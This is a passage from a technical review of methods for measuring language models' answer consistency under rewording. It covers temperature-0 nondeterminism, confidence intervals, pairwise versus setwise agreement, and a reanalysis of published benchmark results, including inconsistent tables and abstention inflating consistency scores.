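Many researchers try to avoid random variation by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model pick the most probable next word. The output can still vary because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order can depend on how many other users' requests the provider is processing. If two words are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then change too.

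*GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large open model gave 80 different responses in 1,000 runs at temperature 0. When the company used software whose calculations do not depend on the number of simultaneous requests, all 1,000 responses were identical. A system running such software can handle about a third fewer requests, and commercial providers do not currently guarantee identical responses.

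Researchers cannot set the temperature of some reasoning models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that OpenAI's interface rejects requests that set a temperature for its reasoning models, while DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting and ignores it. A researcher using DeepSeek's model could therefore report a temperature of 0 in good faith when the model was sampling at random.

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, an early attempt to measure the problem, tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on eight multiple-choice tasks, running every prompt ten times at temperature 0. Its total agreement rate on the chosen options is setwise agreement computed over repeated runs instead of rewordings. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's rate was 99.6% on logical deduction but only 50% on college mathematics. Mixtral 8x7B's rates were 74.8% and 7%. Mixtral's setwise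 agreement over ten rewordings of those mathematics questions would probably have been close to 0 even if the wording made no difference.

Agreement was lower when the models wrote longer responses. A likely reason, given in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), is that each additional word is another chance for a small numerical difference to affect the output. In the earlier study, the output of Llama 3 8B did not vary when the model was run locally without the usual speed optimisations.

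More recent measurements show less variation in the answers. Faghih and colleagues ran 6,596 wordings of GSM8K questions twice at temperature 0, on three models and a reasoning version of one of them. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Even if these changes were spread evenly over the questions, the total agreement rate on correctness over ten runs would be about 89% or higher. The text of the responses varies much more. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, for GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, the number of distinct responses was 24% of the number of runs when the prompt was unchanged and 57% when the input varied.

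Even a small amount of random variation can noticeably lower setwise agreement. If 2.2% of answers change between two runs, chance alone lowers pairwise agreement by 2.2 points, but with ten wordings it can lower setwise agreement by up to about 11 points.

Temperature 0 can also exaggerate the effect of wording. If one wording gives "yes" a 51% chance and another gives it a 49% chance, the first always gets "yes" at temperature 0 and the second always gets "no". With ordinary sampling, the two wordings disagree about half the time, but so do two runs of the same wording, which shows that the wording makes almost no difference. Temperature 0 can hide a large effect as well. If "yes" has a 95% chance with one wording and a 55% chance with another, both always get "yes".

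Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can bias the score or turn variation between runs into variation between questions. If users will get randomly sampled answers, it is better to test the model with the same sampling settings and run each wording several times.

### How precise is the score?

A test with 400 questions and ten wordings of each has 18,000 pairs but only 400 independent observations, one per question. Pairs from the same question are related, so one odd answer in a set creates nine conflicting pairs, and an ambiguous question may have many more.

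For setwise agreement, each question scores 0 or 1, and the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/N). With S = 0.55 and N = 400, the standard error is 0.025. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.50 to 0.60. Two models that score 0.55 and 0.58 on such a test may well be equally consistent.

For pairwise agreement, the standard error is the standard deviation of the sets' scores divided by √N. If 55% of the sets are unanimous, 25% split 9-1 and 20% split 5-5, pairwise agreement is 0.84 with a standard error of 1.1 points. Treating all 18,000 pairs as independent would give 0.3 points, about a quarter of the correct figure.

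A bootstrap gives an interval for any of the measures, including kappa. It draws 400 questions at random from the test, with replacement, keeps all the answers to each one, and recalculates the score. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, resamples whole groups of answers in this way, because treating repeated answers to a question as independent makes the error look too small.

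Sometimes the questions themselves come in groups. Miller points out that reading-comprehension tests such as RACE have several questions about each passage. If a passage is confusing, all of its questions may have unstable answers, so the bootstrap should resample whole passages. To compare two models on the same questions, the bootstrap should draw the same questions for both and calculate the difference in each resample.

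Standard-error formulas and the bootstrap can fail on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formulas when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if the answers agree within every one of a test's 50 sets, both the formula for S and the bootstrap give a standard error of 0. But a model whose true setwise agreement is 0.94 would get a perfect score on a 50-set test about 5% of the time. Bayesian intervals avoid this problem.

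Intervals of this kind do not correct for faulty paraphrases. With a fault rate of 3%, a model whose real setwise agreement is 1 would have an estimated agreement of 0.76, and a larger test would only make that estimate more precise.

### More questions or more wordings?

With a fixed budget, testing more wordings per question means testing fewer questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers to given questions from the noise due to using only a sample of all possible questions. Collecting more answers to the same questions reduces only the first kind.

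The table shows the consequences for a total of 2,000 answers, with standard errors in points. The model never changes its answer on 80% of questions and chooses between two answers with equal probability on the rest.

| Wordings | Questions | Pairwise | Standard error | Setwise | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.81 | 2.0 |
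| 10 | 200 | 0.90 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 4.0 |

Using many questions with few wordings each gives a more precise estimate of pairwise agreement here. If the model were equally unstable on every question, the choice would hardly matter. With 95% of wordings getting the usual answer, the standard error would be about 0.9 points in all four rows. A researcher who only wants an average pairwise score therefore loses little by using two or three wordings per question, although that is too few to find out which questions or wordings lead to inconsistent answers.

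The number of wordings is part of the definition of a setwise agreement score, so it should not be chosen for precision. Someone who wants to know whether ten wordings all get the same answer has to test ten wordings, and can then use the rest of the budget to test more questions.

Faghih and colleagues tested this trade-off on their own data. They drew smaller tests that used no more prompts than one run of the benchmark in its original wording, and required each score to be within five points of the full result at least 95% of the time. With two wordings for each of 317 MMLU questions, both average accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly in both wordings met this standard for all 20 models. With three wordings for each of 211 questions, average accuracy still met it for all 20, but the share answered correctly in all three wordings met it for only 30% of the models.

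Setwise agreement can tell models apart about as well as pairwise agreement despite its larger standard error, because the differences between models are often larger too. For example, suppose two models give their usual answer to 95% and 97% of wordings, and each is tested on 400 separate questions with ten wordings per question. They differ by 3.7 points on pairwise agreement and 14 points on setwise agreement. The difference is 4.6 times its standard error on the pairwise measure and 4.2 times on the setwise measure.

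### What to report

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, faced a similar problem with scores for explanations of what goes on inside language models. The scores depended more on choices such as which text samples the researchers used than on the differences they were supposed to measure. They therefore proposed a short list of details that every paper should give, based on the sources of variation they had found. A similar list for consistency under rewording might look like this, with an invented test as the example:

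| Detail | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Set size | 400 questions with ten wordings each, including the original |
| Pair definition | All 45 pairs of different wordings, averaged within each question and then over questions |
| Label rule | Final number, with equivalent fractions and decimals merged and refusals as a separate label |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, which the provider confirms the model uses; five runs per wording; disagreement within wordings 4% |
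| Paraphrase validation | Three people checked 500 randomly chosen paraphrases and found that 2% changed the meaning; no duplicates |
| Interval | 95% bootstrap interval, resampling whole questions |

If any of these details is missing, readers may be unable to tell whether two published scores differ because of the models or the tests. A setwise score of 0.76, for example, could come from an unstable model or from a stable one tested with a few faulty paraphrases.

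Publishing the label of every answer along with the wordings is even better, because others can then calculate whichever measure they need and check suspicious paraphrases themselves. Faghih and colleagues have released their wordings, the models' full answers and the grades.

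## One set of results scored both ways

Few studies score the same answers both pairwise and setwise. Faghih and colleagues published both kinds of score for 13 models on four benchmarks. In their results, the choice of measure mostly doesn't change which models look consistent. The choice of labels and the treatment of unanswered questions matter more.

SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, and GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics. The models answered in their own words, with random sampling switched off. Four language models graded each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a label counted only if at least three graders chose it. This is probably why each model has results for a different number of questions, between 343 and 419 of the 511 in the TruthfulQA sample. Comparisons between models therefore use partly different questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases,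 helped to check them and was one of the four graders, which may have raised its own scores.

On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's labels differ for about 10% of pairs of wordings, but about 30% of sets of wordings contain conflicting labels. For GPT-3.5, the figures are 16% and 46%. The table gives both disagreement rates for every model, in percent. Lower rates mean more consistency.

| Model | SimpleQA pairs | SimpleQA sets | TruthfulQA pairs | TruthfulQA sets | GSM8K pairs | GSM8K sets | MATH-500 pairs | MATH-500 sets |
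| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 38.9 | 10 | 30.1 | 8 | 26.5 | 3 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 9 | 26.0 | 13 | 35.4 | 8 | 26.7 | 3 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 44.6 | 14 | 38.4 | 9 | 28.1 | 5 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19 | 48.8 | 16 | 45.8 | 16 | 51.0 | 13 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 16 | 43.3 | 18 | 50.5 | 17 | 52.1 | 11 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2 | 7.0 | 17 | 45.2 | 14 | 42.7 | 15 | 37.1 |
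| Qwen-2.5 7B | 3 | 7.0 | 16 | 43.7 | 11 | 36.2 | 8 | 20.1 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 5 | 15.6 | 21 | 54.2 | 23 | 64.9 | 13 | 34.1 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 22 | 61.0 | 19 | 50.1 | 16 | 46.9 | 11 | 31.1 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 20 | 55.4 | 23 | 59.6 | 12 | 36.5 | 7 | 19.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 17 | 45.4 | 15 | 43.7 | 11 | 34.3 | 4 | 12.6 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 18 | 49.5 | 13 | 37.4 | 9 | 28.8 | 3 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 17 | 48.9 | 13 | 34.8 | 9 | 28.8 | 5 | 15.8 |

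The figures for pairs are the IID-mismatch rates from the paper's appendix tables on entropy and mode share. These rates count each wording as matching itself, which makes them slightly too low, but by about the same proportion for every model on a benchmark. The figures for sets combine two shares from the appendix tables on flip rates, which list divided sets separately for questions the model got right and wrong in the original wording. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, the shares correspond to 70 of 309 sets and 52 of 96 sets, for a total of 122 of 405, or 30.1%. On the mathematics benchmarks, both columns use correct/incorrect labels.

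### The rankings barely change

The thirteen models form 78 pairs, or 312 over the four benchmarks, and the two measures rank only four of these model pairs in opposite orders. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's answers disagree on more pairs of wordings than those of Qwen-3 14B and Qwen-3 32B, but it has slightly fewer divided sets than either. On TruthfulQA, the same is true of Llama-3.1 8B compared with GPT-3.5, and of Qwen-3 1.7B compared with Llama-3 8B.

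None of these reversals is convincing, because the setwise rates involved differ by at most 0.7 points. If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points on SimpleQA and 3.5 on TruthfulQA. Another 18 pairs of models tie on pairwise disagreement because the paper rounds it to the nearest percentage point. The paper reports mode share to one more digit, and on GSM8K mode share ranks all 13 models in the same order as the setwise rate.

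The two rankings could differ only if some models' divided sets were closer to unanimity than others', and here they are all about equally close. Dividing a model's pairwise rate by its setwise rate gives the average disagreement within its divided sets. This average is between 0.30 and 0.35 for every model on GSM8K, and between 0.33 and 0.39 on TruthfulQA. A set of eight wordings would score 0.22 if one answer differed from the rest and 0.38 if the answers split 6-2, so the averages are roughly what we would expect from sets with one or two dissenting answers.

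Among models that tie on pairs, the largest gap in the share of divided sets is on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3 1.7B both have a pairwise rate of 16%, but 51.0% of GPT-3.5's sets are divided, compared with 46.9% of Qwen-3 1.7B's. The difference is slightly under two standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

### Two versions of the setwise rate

The non-determinism rates quoted in the section on setwise agreement come from the paper's summary table of instability. That table gives 15.1% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, but the flip-rate tables imply 26.5%. The summary table's rates are also lower on TruthfulQA (21.0% against 30.1%), SimpleQA (29.7% against 38.9%) and MATH-500 (7.7% against 9.8%). Faghih and colleagues do not explain the discrepancies, and no corrected version of the paper seems to have appeared.

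Other figures in the paper support the higher rates. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 answered at least one wording correctly for 85.7% of questions and every wording correctly for 58.5%, so at least 27.2% of its sets must contain both a correct answer and some other label. This rules out the summary table's 21.0% but is compatible with 30.1%.

The all-correct rates on GSM8K conflict too. For GPT-4.1, the flip-rate table gives 70.0% and the table of any-correct rates gives 87.2%. Subtracting these from its any-correct rate of 96.5% puts the share of mixed sets at either 26.5% or 9.3%. With two labels, the IID-mismatch rate of a mixed set cannot exceed 0.5, so 9.3% mixed sets could produce an overall rate of at most 4.7%, but the published rate is 8%. The 26.5% is exactly the setwise rate that the flip-rate table implies, and the same subtraction gives the implied rate for the other 12 models to within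 rounding.

MATH-500 also has two all-correct rates for GPT-4.1, 84.6% in the flip-rate table and 88.1% in the any-correct table. Subtracting 84.6% from the any-correct rate gives 11.9% mixed sets instead of 9.8%, probably because the any-correct rate on this benchmark includes the original wording, while the setwise rate covers only the paraphrases.

Leaving out the original wording cannot explain the gap of more than 11 points on GSM8K. It can hide a disagreement only if the original is the only wording whose label differs, and GPT-4.1's original label differs from the majority on just 3.1% of the problems.

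The finding about rankings doesn't depend on which setwise rates are right. With the summary table's rates, the two measures again rank four pairs of models differently, all on TruthfulQA.

### Right or wrong, or which number?

For MATH-500, Faghih and colleagues also compared the answers themselves, so two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. This reverses the order of the two Llama models.

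| | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy on the paraphrases | 26.6% | 52.4% |
| Pairwise disagreement, correct/incorrect | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Pairwise disagreement, numerical answers | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Mode share, correct/incorrect | 91.7% | 89.4% |
| Mode share, numerical answers | 60.0% | 74.0% |

Llama-3 8B gets most of the problems wrong, and it often gives several different wrong answers to the same problem. When answers are labeled only as correct or incorrect, all of those wrong answers count as matching. The resulting figure of 0.11 does not reflect that someone who asks the model the same question twice in different words will get two different numbers nearly half the time.

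Much of Llama-3 8B's lead with correct/incorrect labels also comes from its low accuracy. If someone shuffled each model's answers among the problems, correctness would differ for 39% of pairs with Llama-3 8B and 50% with Llama-3.1 8B. Correcting for this gives the two models almost the same score, 0.72 and 0.70.

Changing the labels reverses the order of seven of the 78 pairs of models on MATH-500. Switching from the pairwise to the setwise measure while keeping the correct/incorrect labels reverses none. On GSM8K, the new labels don't change the order of any models but do widen the gaps between them. Pairwise disagreement rises from 23% to 42% for Qwen-3 0.6B and only from 9% to 11% for Qwen-3 14B, which makes few mistakes and so has few wrong answers that could differ.

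The paper does not report setwise rates for numerical answers. How far they exceed the correct/incorrect rates depends on how many all-wrong sets contain different wrong answers.

### Consistent because it declines to answer

On SimpleQA, Qwen-2.5 7B gave inconsistent answers far less often than GPT-4.1, in 3% of pairs compared with 14%, and in 7% of sets compared with 39%. But it declined to answer 97% of the questions and got only 0.4% right in the original wording, while GPT-4.1 declined 12% and got 38% right. Llama-3.1 8B, which has the lowest pairwise disagreement rate, declined 96%.

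Neither a pairwise nor a setwise score corrects for this. Chance correction helps, as it does with a classifier that always outputs "yes". Shuffling Qwen-2.5 7B's labels among the questions would make about 6% of pairs differ, so the actual 3% is about half of what chance would produce. Shuffling GPT-4.1's labels would make about 60% differ, compared with the actual 14%. The chance-corrected scores are therefore about 0.5 for Qwen-2.5 7B and 0.8 for GPT-4.1.

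Qwen-2.5 7B appears to have got only five questions right, and the paraphrases of four of them got conflicting labels. Five questions are too few for a reliable rate, but overall agreement is clearly a poor measure of how dependable this model's correct answers are.

GPT-4.1-mini has a different advantage on SimpleQA, where it hardly ever declines to answer and 80% of its answers are wrong. The benchmark gives every wrong answer the same label, so many of the model's matching pairs may be two different wrong answers. Its pairwise disagreement is 9%, compared with 14% for GPT-4.1, but this lead disappears after correcting for chance, with scores of 0.74 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1.

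Abstention can also make an improvement look like a loss of consistency. Long step-by-step reasoning made the Qwen-3 models more consistent on average, but on SimpleQA it raised the smallest model's disagreement from 5% to 23% of pairs and from 16% to 63% of sets. That model declined 90% of the questions without reasoning but only 38% with it. Almost all of its additional answers were wrong, so this change wasn't much of an improvement, but a model that began answering correctly would also lose some of the agreement it had gained by declining.

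### Why are the easier problems less stable?

GPT-4.1 gave both right and wrong answers to 26.5% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K when they were reworded, but to 9.8% of the competition problems in MATH-500. These setwise rates could differ because the GSM8K sets were larger. But the pairwise rates, which hardly depend on set size, also differ, at 8% and 3%, so set size is probably not the main reason.

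The contrast is stronger for the larger Qwen-3 models when they reason at length. The four with at least 4 billion parameters disagree on 7 to 8% of pairs on GSM8K and 1% on MATH-500. They solve about 95% of the GSM8K problems and at least 99% of the MATH-500 problems in the original wording.

Faulty paraphrases may be responsible for much of this. Human checkers agreed with the automatic filter on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs, the lowest figure of the four benchmarks. The average GSM8K problem has 8.44 paraphrases. If 7.6% of paraphrases were faulty, spread evenly over the problems, and every fault changed the answer, about half of the sets would be divided even for a perfectly stable model. Only about a quarter of the strongest models' sets are divided, so some faults must be harmless or concentrated in a few problems. But faulty paraphrases could still account for most of those divided sets.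 The five strongest models in the main comparison have nearly the same setwise rate, between 26.5% and 28.8%, as one would expect if the same faulty paraphrases changed the answers of all five.

Faghih and colleagues tested this by requiring a second model to approve each GSM8K paraphrase. With GPT-5 as the second judge, the mismatch rate between the original and the majority changed as follows:

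| Model | One judge | Two judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.7% | 18.8% |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is. That is true for the weakest models, whose rates hardly changed. But the stricter filter removed about a quarter to a half of the mismatches for four of the five strongest models, and about a seventh for the fifth, Qwen-3 14B. They also report that the gap between the any-correct and all-correct rates remained substantial, but they show it only in a chart and don't list the setwise rates.

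Faulty paraphrases also make it harder to tell whether models memorised the original problems. All 13 models were less accurate on the GSM8K paraphrases than on the originals, by 3.3 to 6.4 points on average. This drop would occur if the models had memorised some of the originals, but also if some paraphrases no longer had the original answer. Faghih and colleagues point out that models often fail on an original and succeed on its paraphrases, which memorisation of the original would not explain. This is a good argument that memorisation isn't the whole explanation, but it could still account for part of the drop.

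### Correct answers that depend on the wording

Average accuracy doesn't show most of these changes. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B got 16.9% of the questions right in their original wording, and also 16.9% when each question was scored by the most common label among its paraphrases. Yet the two labels differed on 23.1% of the questions. The published rates imply that the model lost a right answer on 22 questions and gained one on 22 others, so its accuracy stayed the same. On another 45 questions, the label changed between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

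The all-correct and any-correct rates together show how much a model's correctness depends on the wording. In this table, the all-correct rates come from the flip-rate tables and the any-correct rates come from the any-correct tables. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1, original | GPT-4.1, all correct | GPT-4.1, any correct | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, all correct | GPT-3.5, any correct |
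| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 25.0 | 49.2 | 9.1 | 2.1 | 14.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 58.5 | 85.7 | 52.3 | 29.8 | 69.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 70.0 | 96.5 | 80.6 | 43.4 | 94.4 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 84.6 | 96.5 | 44.8 | 26.2 | 64.1 |

On GSM8K, the two models differ by two points on the any-correct rate but by 27 points on the all-correct rate. GPT-3.5 solves nearly all of these problems in at least one wording, but it gets every wording right for fewer than half of them.

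A right answer to the original wording is a better sign of stability on some benchmarks than on others. On TruthfulQA, 23% of GPT-4.1's sets were divided when it got the original right, compared with 54% when it didn't. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the share was higher when it got the original right (60%) than when it didn't (41%). GPT-4o declined more than half of these questions, and a model can repeat a refusal more easily than it can repeat an obscure fact.

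Faghih and colleagues interpret the any-correct rate as a model's latent knowledge, because a correct guess is unlikely when the answer could be almost anything. This argument is more persuasive for questions about an exact date than for questions with only a few plausible answers. To make use of this knowledge, they had models paraphrase a SimpleQA question before answering it. The share of correct answers rose for six of the seven models, and they say this helps bridge the gap.

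Most of that gain came with many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. The share of attempted questions it got right fell from 19% to 15%, and Qwen-2.5 7B's fell from 17% to 5%. GPT-4.1 is the clearest success, with correct answers up 2.4 points and wrong ones up only 0.2. GPT-4o was the only model to give fewer correct answers, but it also gave fewer wrong ones and was right more often when it answered. For most of these models, the method seems to have made them answer more often, with little sign that it made them better at retrieving stored knowledge.

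### Two older comparisons

In their 2024 study of trolley problems, Jin and colleagues also reported several measures for the same answers. They tested Llama 3 8B and 70B on five paraphrases in 14 languages, including English, Chinese, Khmer and Yoruba.

The same models had a pairwise agreement of 81%, which sounds high, but a Fleiss's kappa of 0.56, which is only moderate on the scale that Jin and colleagues cite. If both figures come from the same answers, the agreement expected by chance is about 57%. With two options, that means one was chosen about 68% of the time. Jin and colleagues mention that the 70B model was more consistent than the 8B one, but they give only combined figures, so it's unclear whether the measures would rank the models differently.

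Bremerman and colleagues compared how their group-size score, CONSIST, and their pairwise score ranked four versions of a translation model. The rankings were identical. The pairwise score uses BLEU, a standard formula for comparing translations. The table gives their results for Portuguese to English, along with the quality of the translations.

| Version of the model | Quality (BLEU) | CONSIST | Pairwise BLEU |
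| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without further training | 49.5 | 54.7 | 58.3 |
| Trained on the most common wording of each sentence | 51.2 | 47.3 | 53.0 |
| Trained on ten random wordings of each sentence | 67.3 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| Trained on all wordings | 66.7 | 77.6 | 78.3 |

The ranking by consistency differs from the ranking by quality. Training on only the most common wordings slightly improved the translations but made them less consistent, and training on all the wordings gave the most consistent translations but not the highest-quality ones.

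Bremerman and colleagues take the match as a reason to use CONSIST, which is quicker to calculate. Their Portuguese test averages 136 wordings per sentence, or 9,180 pairs to compare. The match is reassuring, but the four versions differ by at least five points on both scores, which makes agreement easy. Pairwise BLEU is higher for every version, as expected, because it gives partial credit for similar translations.

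### XParaCon: measuring the spread of accuracy

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, took a different approach and compared accuracies instead of answers. Each multiple-choice question has three wordings: the original, a paraphrase by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answers each wording eight times, with the options in a different random order each time, so each wording has its own accuracy. XParaCon is based on the standard deviation of the three accuracies, averaged over the questions:

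XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation).

Higher scores mean more consistency, and each additional point halves the standard deviation. On general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.19 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.43, which correspond to average standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.09.

If each wording is run only once, a change in the answer caused by moving the options could look like an effect of the rewording. Averaging over eight option orders reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

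But XParaCon doesn't measure whether the model chooses the same option when the wording changes. A model that chooses a different wrong option for each wording has an accuracy of 0 on all of them, so its spread is 0 and its score is infinite, even though pairwise and setwise agreement on the chosen options are both 0. A model that always picks the first option would also have no spread if all three wordings use the same eight orders.

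Even a model that guessed at random would score fairly well on XParaCon. With four options and eight attempts, its accuracy would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The standard deviation across three wordings would average between 0.11 and 0.14, depending on which formula Choi used, and XParaCon would be roughly 2.9 to 3.2. That is higher than the general-knowledge scores of three of the ten models in the comparison, including Llama 3.1 8B, which was 78% accurate.

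On the mathematics questions, Mistral 7B scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B (2.73 against 1.92), although it answered 34% correctly and Llama answered 74% correctly. Choi also fine-tuned three small models to check their answers against a paraphrase. This raised XParaCon in five of six cases. The exception was Mistral 7B on mathematics, where accuracy rose from 34% to 41% but XParaCon fell slightly.

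The selection of questions puts Llama 3.1 8B at a particular disadvantage. Choi used this model to choose them, keeping only questions it got right in all eight orders for one or two of the three wordings, so it had already been inconsistent on every question in the benchmark. It has the lowest XParaCon of the ten models on both general knowledge and mathematics, but the selection would have lowered its score in any case.

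The selection step provides an ordinary consistency score for Llama 3.1 8B if each wording is labeled by whether the model was right in all eight orders. Of 31,610 candidate questions, 10,274 had conflicting labels across their three wordings, so setwise agreement was 67%. The share of questions with conflicting labels ranged from 16% on the science questions of ARC to 39% on MathQA. With three wordings and two possible labels, setwise agreement of 67% implies pairwise agreement of 78%.
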